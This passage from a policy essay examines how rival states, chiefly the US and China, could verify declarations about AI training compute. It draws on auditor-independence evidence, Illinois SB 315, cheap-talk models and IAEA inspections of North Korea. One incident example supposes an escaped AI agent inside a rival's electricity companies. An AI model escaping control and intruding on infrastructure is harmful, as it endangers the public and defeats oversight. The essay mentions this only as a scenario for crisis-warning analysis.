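- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, while the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average;
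- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit;
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

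Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra for a good report. Repeat visits alone would do little if lenient auditors still won more business, and a randomly assigned auditor would still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence, from outside the random comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

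The researchers caution that other industries may behave differently, and AI has fewer auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study. If only three or four organisations can audit a leading AI company, assigning them at random changes little, and all of them may worry about losing access to the same few companies. Repeat checks are more promising. Nobody can measure an old training run again, but a second team could repeat different stretches of it from the saved checkpoints and compare its results with the first team's. The plants also knew that Gujarat's regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. An AI company might respond less to an honest audit if nobody could act on it.

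Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, resembles the old Gujarat system in that the company being assessed pays its assessor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs, which would remove the fee but still let Anthropic decide which evaluators get access.

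### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers above the revenue and compute thresholds that California also uses must commission an annual audit. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties or materially deviated from them, so the law comes close to requiring a positive conclusion.

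The law only partly secures the auditor's independence. It bars the developer and auditor from having any financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer hires the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, just as the plants did in Gujarat before the experiment, so it could still prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

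SB 315 is weakest on outside evidence. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls over compliance. An auditor can assess most of that using information from the developer's documents and staff. The auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and so could approve everything without testing claim (a).

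The state may not see the full report either. The developer keeps the complete version, publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and sends that copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the redacted material. If a government later passed such a report to a rival, it might be vouching for parts it had never read. At AAL-3, by contrast, an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audit itself.

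The White House accord will bring in auditors sooner, but leaves more for the companies to decide. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls on its models are working. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. An auditor could reach a positive conclusion under the accord, but the strength of that conclusion would depend on which auditor the company chose and what it let the auditor see. Checking whether controls work also does not require anyone to add up training compute.

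The companies have also agreed to a deadline for hiring auditors that falls before the deadline for setting standards. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who starts work on 1 January could therefore spend a month examining a company's controls before the company has to set the standards for them.

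## Why a rival discounts a government's own assurance

However good the auditors of an American AI company are, their report would reach Beijing through Washington, and a report on a Chinese company would reach Washington through Beijing. The receiving state therefore has to judge the sending government as well as the company. The case for discounting what that government passes on has four steps:

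1. A clean report raises a reader's confidence only if the checker would have reported a falsehood after finding one.
2. Audit standards try to secure this by requiring a checker with no stake in the result.
3. A government that sends a declaration to a rival does have a stake, because it cares what the rival believes.
4. The rival therefore can't assume that the government would have reported a falsehood, even if the same check is perfectly sound for readers at home.

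The second step depends on professional bodies and courts that can punish an auditor who breaks the independence rules. It does not require auditors to be neutral by nature, and the experiment in Gujarat showed that many are not. When a government vouches for figures to a rival, there is usually no higher authority that could punish it for breaking such rules.

Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules because each side fears falling behind the other. A government may therefore see a hidden training run as a national asset when a rival asks about it, even if its own regulator would punish the company at home.

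One could accept all four steps and still think the discount should be small. Its size depends on how far the two governments' interests diverge.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists have studied this problem since Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a listener can learn from someone who knows more but wants something different. The speaker sends a message and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both. Sobel and Crawford proved that the speaker will not give an exact value in such a situation, but will at most reveal which of several ranges the value lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the listener can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and repaired them, so the theorem stands.)

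Suppose a company's training compute is between 0 and 10 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rival thinks every value in this range is equally likely. The rival wants as accurate an estimate as possible. The government reporting the figure wants to look restrained, so it would like the rival's estimate to be 1 × 10^26 FLOP too low. If the rival believed any number it received, the government would report 1 × 10^26 FLOP less than the true figure. The rival knows this, so it won't take an exact number at face value.

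The rival can still learn whether the figure is above or below 7 × 10^26. It takes the midpoint of whichever range the government reports, so it estimates 3.5 × 10^26 for "below" and 8.5 × 10^26 for "above". A government whose true figure is 8 × 10^26 would like the rival to believe 7 × 10^26, which is closer to the "above" estimate than to the "below" one, so it truthfully reports "above". If the government wanted the estimate to be only 0.2 × 10^26 too low, it could credibly report which of five ranges the figure falls in. If it wanted the estimate to be 2.5 × 10^26 too low or more, the rival would learn nothing from its reports.

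Claim (b), that the company made no other large run, is a worse case. In *Lecture 4*, for economics students at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) points out that costless messages are useless if the speaker always wants the same response, whatever the truth. A government that wants to look restrained would like its rival to believe claim (b) whether or not there was a second run, so its bare assurance carries no information. An admission that there was a second run would be much more believable, because the government would be speaking against its own interest.

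### Why states mislead each other

In these examples, the rival knows which way the government would like to mislead it, but in practice it may not. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. He answered that states that disagree about who is stronger could in principle share what they know, but they also want a good bargain, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their strength. At other times they have a reason to hide it, for example because revealing it would make them vulnerable or look like the aggressor.

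A government might likewise understate training compute to avoid alarming a rival, or overstate it to win concessions. If the rival can't tell which, it can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed amount.

Fearon's historical cases show that rivals discount honest statements too. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but German leaders largely ignored it because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing.

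Before the war with Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians would not have believed them if they had simply said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. AI companies have a similar problem, because the model size and training data that would best support a declared figure are also the secrets they most want to keep.

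Better declarations would remove only one cause of conflict between rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that the greater danger comes from states being unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Accurate figures for past compute use would do little to build that trust.

### A ceiling on domestic checks

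The earlier calculation of what a suspicious reader learns from a clean result assumed that the checker reports honestly. A simple model can drop that assumption. Like the company, the model is invented for illustration, and its percentages are not estimates of any real government's behaviour.

A false declaration can reach the rival with a clean report in two ways. The government may collude, meaning that it would clear the declaration whatever the check found. Call the probability of this c. Otherwise the government is honest but the check may miss the falsehood, with a probability equal to the detection risk, d. The share of false declarations that pass is therefore

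c + (1 − c) × d.

If all true declarations pass, a clean report is 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c) × d) times as likely when the declaration is true as when it is false. This ratio is the report's *evidential strength*. A report with a strength of 3 should triple the rival's odds that the declaration is true, while one with a strength of 1 should leave them unchanged.

The table compares a rival who puts the probability of collusion at 20 per cent with a reader who rules it out. The last column assumes the rival initially thought the declaration as likely to be false as true.

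| Level of assurance | Detection risk | Strength without collusion | Strength if c is 20% | Rival's remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through reporting | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 48% |
| Documentary review | 70% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 43% |
| Limited assurance | 40% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 34% |
| Independently verified attestation | 10% | 10 | 3.6 | 22% |

Collusion makes little difference at the lowest level, where there is little assurance to lose, but it removes almost two thirds of the strength of the best check. For the rival, even a perfect domestic check could not exceed a strength of 5, because collusion would let one false declaration in five pass however good the instruments were. If the government reduced its detection risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the strength would rise from 10 to 100 for the trusting reader but only from 3.6 to 4.8 for the rival.

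A rival may discount even an independently verified attestation, because the definition requires the checker to be independent only of the company. A national institute that takes orders from a minister can meet that requirement. If some of the inspectors came from the rival state, the sending government could no longer clear a false declaration by itself. It could still try to fool them, and the model would represent this as a higher detection risk.

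Nobody can measure c. Two analysts in the same foreign ministry might put it at 5 per cent and 50 per cent, which would give ceilings of 20 and 2. The model can't settle their disagreement, but it shows that they should be arguing about the sending government, not the quality of its meters.

### A test by the receiving state

The rival can test some declared figures itself. If a company sells access to a model, the rival can buy access and repeat the declared tests. It can also use satellite pictures of a data centre to judge whether the cooling equipment fits the declared megawatts. It has no comparable way to test the declared training compute of an unreleased model.

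Suppose that the rival's test misses 30 per cent of falsehoods and that its errors are independent of the sending government's. The probability that a false declaration passes both checks is then the product of its probabilities of passing each. With pass-through reporting and c at 20 per cent, 92 per cent of falsehoods pass the government and 30 per cent of those pass the test, so about 28 per cent pass both. The strength is 3.6, the same as for an independently verified attestation of a figure the rival cannot test. If the rival could also test the attested figure, the strength would be about 12.

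A government with little money for inspectors could therefore gain a good deal by choosing to declare things that its rival can test.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the errors are independent. A government that colludes would hardly sign a false report and then leave the rival's test alone. It might make the company sell a weaker version of the declared model, or move the cooling equipment under a roof. Suppose the test misses 80 per cent of falsehoods when the government colludes and still only 30 per cent when it doesn't. The share of unchecked falsehoods that pass is then

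0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.38,

and the strength falls from 3.6 to 2.7. An unchecked but testable figure is still better evidence than limited assurance on a figure the rival can't test, but it no longer matches the attestation. If the colluding government could hide everything, the rival's test would catch only the falsehoods of honest governments, and the ceiling of 5 would return.

Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to cheat on AI agreements will come from well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. The rival would learn little about how often checks miss cheating by such states from a miss rate measured on careless companies.

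### What nuclear inspectors take from the state

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept *safeguards*, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. When negotiators designed the system in 1970, they intended a national organisation in each country to do as much of the groundwork for these checks as possible, according to an IAEA article.

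Under North Korea's agreement with the IAEA, reprinted in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the state's own accounting is only the groundwork for verification. The state must run a system to account for its nuclear material. The agency then verifies the system's findings, and must make its own measurements and observations in doing so.

| Question | What the state supplies | What the agency can do itself |
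|---|---|---|
| How much material is there? | An initial report, later reports of changes, and a balance after each stocktaking | Measure the material and analyse duplicate samples |
| Are the instruments accurate? | Calibration data | Watch the calibration and test the instruments with its own standard samples |
| Did anything move between visits? | Operating records | Apply seals and install surveillance equipment |
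| Do the reports match the records? | Both sets of documents | Compare them |

Only the comparison in the last row resembles documentary review. The agency can do it at a desk, but under the agreement that is never enough.

A good national accounting system can reduce how often the agency inspects a state's plants, but the agency still takes its own measurements. When it decides how often to inspect a plant, it considers how well the national system works, how promptly the state reports and how closely the state's figures have matched its own. It also considers whether the plant's operators are functionally independent of the national system.

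In AI, the company corresponds to the plant operator and the ministry to the national accounting system, but no organisation yet corresponds to the IAEA.

### The North Korean declaration of 1992

North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium in its initial report, submitted on 4 May 1992. It said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods it had reprocessed in a single campaign in 1990. *Reprocessing* means dissolving used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste. North Korea showed inspectors the plutonium and the waste, and they took samples.

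The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and waste from the same batch should show a matching history. By July, the inspectors had begun to see that the plutonium and waste samples did not match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested several reprocessing campaigns instead of one, but it could not determine whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

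The agency set out to check whether one declared item was correct, and found evidence that the declaration was incomplete. It could do so because two of the declared items were physically connected in a way the state could not easily fake. There was no sign of this in North Korea's own accounts, and the evidence came entirely from the agency's samples. The state controlled the plants, so if the declaration was false, collusion between them was almost certain, and the state's assurance provided almost no evidence that the declaration was true.

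North Korea's attempts to hide the waste also show how concealment affects an outside test. In September 1992, it let two officials into a building that it said had one storey. They saw military equipment and nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since covered. At a nearby site, pictures from that autumn showed someone using earth to cover what looked like a waste store. The road to it had disappeared, and new trees and shrubs had appeared.

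The concealment defeated the visit, as the objection to independent errors would predict. But it also gave the satellites something to photograph, and the burial looked more suspicious than an ordinary waste store would have. Blix explained that the agency cared so much about waste because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A rival looking for a hidden training run should also look for something bulky that the run needs, such as its electricity supply.

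North Korea called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" in a memorandum that its UN ambassador circulated (Pak, 1995, *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*). It said the plutonium figures didn't match because the agency had averaged over damaged fuel rods that it should have calculated separately. It attributed the odd waste to an experiment in 1975, saying that scientists had afterwards poured the leftover solution into the same tank. It also rejected the satellite pictures as forgeries from a hostile third country and insisted that the two sites were military.

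None of these explanations is absurd. Laboratories make calculation errors, and Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in declarations are common and that inspectors usually clear them up. But samples from the two sites could have helped show whether the explanations were true, and North Korea refused to allow them. On 12 March 1993, a month after the agency formally requested a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

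On 1 April 1993, the IAEA's governing board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The board did not conclude that North Korea had built a bomb or even that it had hidden a particular amount of plutonium. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on North Korea's later disabling of monitoring measures notes that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency's September 2022 statement that it had not had access to any location in North Korea since April 2009.

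An outside check can thus show that a declaration is unreliable without establishing the truth. North Korea's complaint about the pictures also points to a difficulty for any receiving state that relies on its own intelligence. The evidence may convince that state's officials, but they may be unable to show it to anyone else, and the accused government can call it a forgery.

### Can a government bind itself?

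Defenders of domestic assurance can reply that lying usually carries a penalty for governments, so the theory of cheap talk, which assumes no penalty, does not describe them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two traditions in economics, one in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and another in which they can lie without penalty. A government is usually somewhere between the two. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a speaker who can talk freely through one channel but is penalized for misreporting through another. A diplomatic note is close to the first channel, while a statement that a named official signs under threat of prosecution is closer to the second.

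To reassure a rival, a threat of punishment has to apply to the government itself. Fines under California's SB 53 may deter a company from lying to officials, but they do not deter US officials from misleading China. A law could make it a crime for officials to send abroad a declaration they know is false, or require them to publish the checker's full conclusion. The rival would still have to judge whether a prosecutor would ever bring the case and whether a court would hear it.

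Leaks and a free press can make lying riskier for a government, even if no one is prosecuted. In 1971, the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, which showed that several administrations had misled the public. But the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, with approval from a court that met in secret, before Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. The press and the courts can expose a government's secrets, but perhaps long after a rival has acted on a false figure.

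Wolitzky's notes suggest another reason to value independent sources. If two informed parties report separately, a listener can sometimes get the truth from both by assuming the worst whenever their reports disagree. This works only if both parties would dislike that response and can't agree on a story beforehand. A company and its ministry can easily agree on one, but a newspaper or a former company engineer is less likely to join them.

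Fearon lists five ways to make an announcement credible, one of which is domestic political costs. The other four, such as mobilising troops, would be absurd as support for a FLOP figure, so domestic costs matter most here. They make a statement credible when voters or legislators would punish a leader for lying. But voters may not punish a president for deceiving a rival, and some would probably approve. Fearon adds that leaders who are very secure in office can't use this method and may have to rely on others, such as their country's international reputation.

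Repeated dealings give a state a reputation to protect. If two states exchange declarations every six months for ten years, each has 20 occasions to lie, and one exposed lie could make the other side distrust the rest. But a lie damages a state's reputation only if the rival discovers it, so a perfect record on claim (b) would mean little if nobody could have discovered a hidden run. A state could also report honestly for years and then lie about the one training run that it thinks will give it a decisive lead. Repeated exchanges therefore give a rival more reason to believe routine figures than the declarations that matter most.

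### Washington and Beijing

These restraints are weaker in Beijing than in Washington. American journalists and judges can embarrass a president in ways that their Chinese counterparts, who work under the authority of the Communist Party, cannot embarrass Xi Jinping. It would therefore be reasonable for Washington to set c higher for China. However, the Chinese government may get into a company's data centres more easily, because Chinese companies are less able to resist it in court.

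Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of collusion is 10 per cent in Washington and that its checks miss 40 per cent of falsehoods. In Beijing, suppose that the probability of collusion is 40 per cent and that the checks miss only 10 per cent. The shares of false declarations that pass are

- Washington: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46;
- Beijing: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

Clean reports from the two governments would have the same evidential strength, about 2.2, but the governments would have to strengthen them in different ways. If Washington cut its detection risk to 10 per cent, the strength of its report would rise to 5.3. Even with perfect checks, Beijing's would reach only 2.5. To raise it further, Beijing would have to bring in checkers it does not control.

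Each side, however, has to estimate the other's c. An American official may think a free press makes collusion in Washington unlikely. A Chinese official may notice that the leading American laboratories signed an accord with the White House, that the government can classify what it chooses, and that American newspapers have their own views about China. If he also puts Washington's c at 40 per cent, better domestic checks will help Washington's credibility no more than Beijing's.

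## Which level is enough for which purpose

A receiving state can sensibly act on a declaration without believing it. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even if most alarms are false, because leaving takes a few minutes and they could die if they stayed.

The same comparison gives a rule for declarations. Let p be the probability that a declaration is true, as the rival sees it after reading the report. Relying on the declaration pays if

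p × gain > (1 − p) × loss,

where the gain is what the rival gets from trusting a true declaration and the loss is what it suffers from trusting a false one. This is the same as saying that the odds of truth, p ÷ (1 − p), must exceed loss ÷ gain. A rival that started with even odds ends up with odds equal to the report's evidential strength. It should therefore rely on the declaration when that strength is greater than the loss divided by the gain.

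If the rival puts the chance of collusion at 20 per cent, the illustrative strengths run from 1.1 for a relayed statement to 3.6 for an independently verified attestation. The rule then gives these results:

- If the ratio of loss to gain is below 1, a relayed statement is enough.
- If it is 3, only independently verified attestation is enough.
- If it is 50, no domestic assurance is enough. The chance of collusion would have to be below 2 per cent, and the check would have to miss almost nothing. With a 1 per cent chance of collusion, the detection risk would also have to be about 1 per cent.

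A rival that is 80 per cent sure a declaration is false starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it is true, so it needs evidence four times as strong as a rival starting at even odds would. The sender's potential gain from lying is not in the formula, but it affects the starting odds because governments are more likely to lie when they have more to gain.

Losses and gains rarely come in the same units. An official may have to weigh a day of disconnected networks against lives, or a delayed data centre against a military disadvantage. Officials have to make that judgement themselves, but two who disagree can use the rule to see whether they differ over the stakes or over the sender's honesty.

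| Purpose | Figures needed | Lowest useful level | Goes stale in | What a lie would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Start time; systems affected; source of the attack; whether it continues | Pass-through reporting | Hours | A distracted rival, or cover for a deliberate attack |
| Correcting exaggerated fears | Data-centre capacity; compute of the largest runs; test results | Pass-through reporting if the rival can test the figure; otherwise independently verified attestation | About six months | Time to build a lead while the rival relaxes |
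| Comparing safety practice | Test methods; safeguards in use; who can stop a release | Pass-through reporting for methods; limited assurance for claims that companies follow them | Days for settings; a year for procedures | A good reputation, or a rival that holds back alone |
| Showing compliance with a limit on training | Every run near the limit; every chip and what it did | Independently verified attestation by inspectors whom the sender does not control | Weeks | Possibly a decisive lead |

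### Warning of an incident

Suppose a government sends its rival a note warning that an escaped AI agent is inside the rival's electricity companies. Disconnecting the affected networks for a day would cost $5 million and, if the warning is true, prevent $100 million of damage. The rival should disconnect them if it thinks the warning has more than a 5% chance of being true, which it would even if it expected nine in ten such warnings to be false.

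Waiting for a check would make the warning less useful. METR's team needed six days at OpenAI to reach preliminary answers about the Hugging Face break-in, and an agent could do a lot of damage in that time. Washington and Moscow also set up their hotline in 1963 because messages were too slow. The security publication Lawfare quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling how he sent telegrams by runner during the Cuban missile crisis and prayed that the man would not stop to chat on the way.

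A government's warning to a rival is fairly believable if it admits something against the government's own interest, and the rival can check it against its own network logs. The government would probably add that nobody ordered the incident. Neither the admission nor the logs help to confirm that claim, because a government would say the same after an accident or a deliberate attack. The rival can act on the warning immediately and wait for evidence before accepting the explanation.

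In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that would both set up procedures for incident notification and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, and argue that such forums survive when they meet regularly and keep their scope narrow.

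Neither the US nor the Chinese government can currently count on having a warning to relay. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies. Requiring companies to report incidents within hours would do more to make warnings available than a team of auditors would.

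### Correcting exaggerated fears

When planners can't see what a rival has, they tend to prepare for the worst case they can't rule out. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010), about the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arms, lists lower worst-case estimates and lower defence spending among the benefits of verification. In AI, a government might rush its laboratories because it wrongly believes a rival is a year ahead.

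An upper limit is often enough to calm such a fear. The invented company's 50,000 chips drew 70 megawatts and could not have performed more than 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If all the AI data centres in a country draw 700 megawatts and use the same kind of chip, its companies together cannot perform more than 3.9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. This limit holds until new sites open or more efficient chips arrive. The compute used in a single run becomes outdated faster as a guide to progress. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a figure from six months ago is half the current one.

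Suppose cancelling a rushed building programme would save the rival $20 billion if the declared capacity is true, but lose it the equivalent of $40 billion if the declaration is false. The ratio of loss to saving is 2, so limited assurance, with a strength of 1.9, falls just short. A figure that the rival can test with satellite pictures, such as capacity in megawatts, has a strength of 2.7 without any check by the sending government, even if a colluding government hides what it can. A government that wants to calm its rival should therefore declare megawatts before it declares FLOP.

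A rival with exaggerated fears is also likely to be very suspicious of the declaration. If it is initially 80 per cent sure that the figure is false, it needs assurance with a strength of 8. Domestic checks can't exceed 5 when the chance of collusion is 20 per cent. An independently verified figure that the rival can also test would reach about 12, provided the two checks fail independently.

Persuading people may take a long time even when inspectors have generous access. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, recalls how long it took to convince the world that Iraq had no Scud missiles, although inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are large.

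### Comparing safety practice

A government that describes how its laboratories test for dangerous abilities gives its rival a method to try. If the method is useless, the rival has wasted a few weeks of its engineers' time, so the ratio is well below 1 and a relayed description is enough. The "best practices" that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange are of this kind. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and moves to closer technical and political cooperation.

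The rival needs more assurance if it plans to change its own rules in response to a declaration. Washington might declare that American companies hold back any model that fails a certain test, and Beijing might consider ordering its companies to do the same. If Beijing did so and the American claim were false, Chinese companies would lose months to competitors who were holding nothing back. If that loss were 1.5 times the gain, documentary review would be too weak, since it is enough only up to a ratio of 1.3, but limited assurance would be enough.

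The US government might struggle to audit every notable American model, even with the cheapest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main federal agency for testing AI has $15 million a year. If it spent all of this on such audits, it could pay for 25 to 50, but American developers released 59 notable models last year.

Some results would also go out of date faster than others. An engineer can loosen a safety filter or give a model access to a new tool in an afternoon, and the auditors' findings may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They recommend reassessing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, looking again after each major release or serious incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing settings automatically. They would let a certificate lapse when its assumptions no longer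 hold, but acknowledge there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger this. Two rivals who meet every six months would therefore learn more by comparing procedures than settings.

### Showing compliance with a limit on training

A limit on training would turn claim (b) into a promise that no company in the country will do a training run above a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. The rival would give up its own large runs in return, so a false declaration could leave it permanently behind. If the rival considers that loss 50 times as great as the gain from a working agreement, it can't rely on the other government's assurance.

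Outside inspectors would remove the limit that collusion puts on domestic checks, but they would have to miss fewer than one hidden run in 50. If each method misses 40 per cent of hidden runs, four independent methods together miss 2.6 per cent and five miss 1 per cent, so the inspectors would need five. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe would be enough in theory, but a state that frightens its engineers could weaken more than one at once.

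Under one arms control standard, described by the Arms Control Association, a party should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in a timely manner before security is jeopardized". The standard doesn't require detecting every violation.

Inspectors have an easier job if they only need to detect "significant" evasion. Since nobody can be totally certain, the question raised in the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification is what scale of evasion would matter militarily. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would break the limit without changing the balance of power, but a run of 10^27 might change it. The larger run would also be harder to hide, because it would occupy 500,000 of the invented company's chips for about 58 days.

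The word "timely" makes the job harder by adding a deadline:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off.

If the company needs another 60 days after that run to refine the model and put it to use, it starts to benefit from the violation 118 days after the run starts. A rival that needs 60 days to respond therefore has to discover the run within 58 days, before the training has finished. Half-yearly declarations would be far too slow, because a run that started on 1 January could produce a working model by the end of April, and the declaration for January to June would arrive in July. Monthly readings from power meters would give the inspectors one or two chances to notice the run in time. Even truthful testimony from a defector would come too late to help if it arrived years afterwards.

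Detection is also useless without a response. Ifft considers responses to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. He stresses that negotiators must carefully define what they are limiting. New START covered missiles, bombers and other things that inspectors could count, yet it needed 90 definitions and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Negotiators of a limit on AI training would have to define a "run" before anyone could count runs.

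### Strong verification or regular exchange

Specialists disagree about how much verification rivals need, partly because they have different purposes in mind. Brundage and colleagues suggest their highest audit level, AAL-4, for US-Chinese cooperation because the auditors would face well-resourced opponents with strong motives to cheat. Governments would probably have to take part, to give the audits legitimacy and to supply secret information, and the auditors might have to come from several countries. For everyday purposes, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

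Scher and Thiergart also design their methods to withstand cheating by states, since they expect governments to be involved in the largest future AI projects. But they say international verification might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strict export controls on chips and very good security for its models. It could then regulate the most advanced AI at home, at least for a time.

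Baker and colleagues emphasise that one-sided restraint could put a country at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. They suggest presuming a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, so that the state cannot avoid a damaging finding by keeping them out. They also caution that even a perfectly verified limit might not make anyone safer, because someone still has to show that the limit reduces the danger.

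Writers on confidence-building measures accept a lower level of assurance. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel have no verification and restrain nobody. It compares them with the 1963 hotline, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

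War on the Rocks also claims that regular exchange creates shared expectations, and that departures from them can provide early warning. Even inaccurate figures might help. If a government always declares two thirds of its true capacity, its rival will underestimate the level but can still calculate the growth rate and notice a sudden jump. Early declarations also provide a baseline. Ifft warns that later quantities are very difficult to establish without an agreed starting point. North Korea's 1992 declaration was useful to inspectors because they could compare it with their samples.

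The Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information, is a less encouraging example. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces, a year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and too late for the announcement to serve as a warning. A state planning a hidden training run would likewise have good reason to keep submitting its usual reports on time.

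Better verification would not win over everyone, because some critics object to the limits themselves. The preface to Krass's book observes that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits, on the grounds that other countries could use them to catch up with the United States.

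Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. But later that year the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a promise that would be very hard to check.

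### When a check reveals too much

States that want an agreement may still refuse the inspections it requires. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state too great a military advantage. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

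In their model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to detect it. They first consider an agreement without inspections, in which the second state relies on its own spies and satellites. Leaving out a factor for the lower value of future payoffs, the first state will comply only if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × A − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance. A is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

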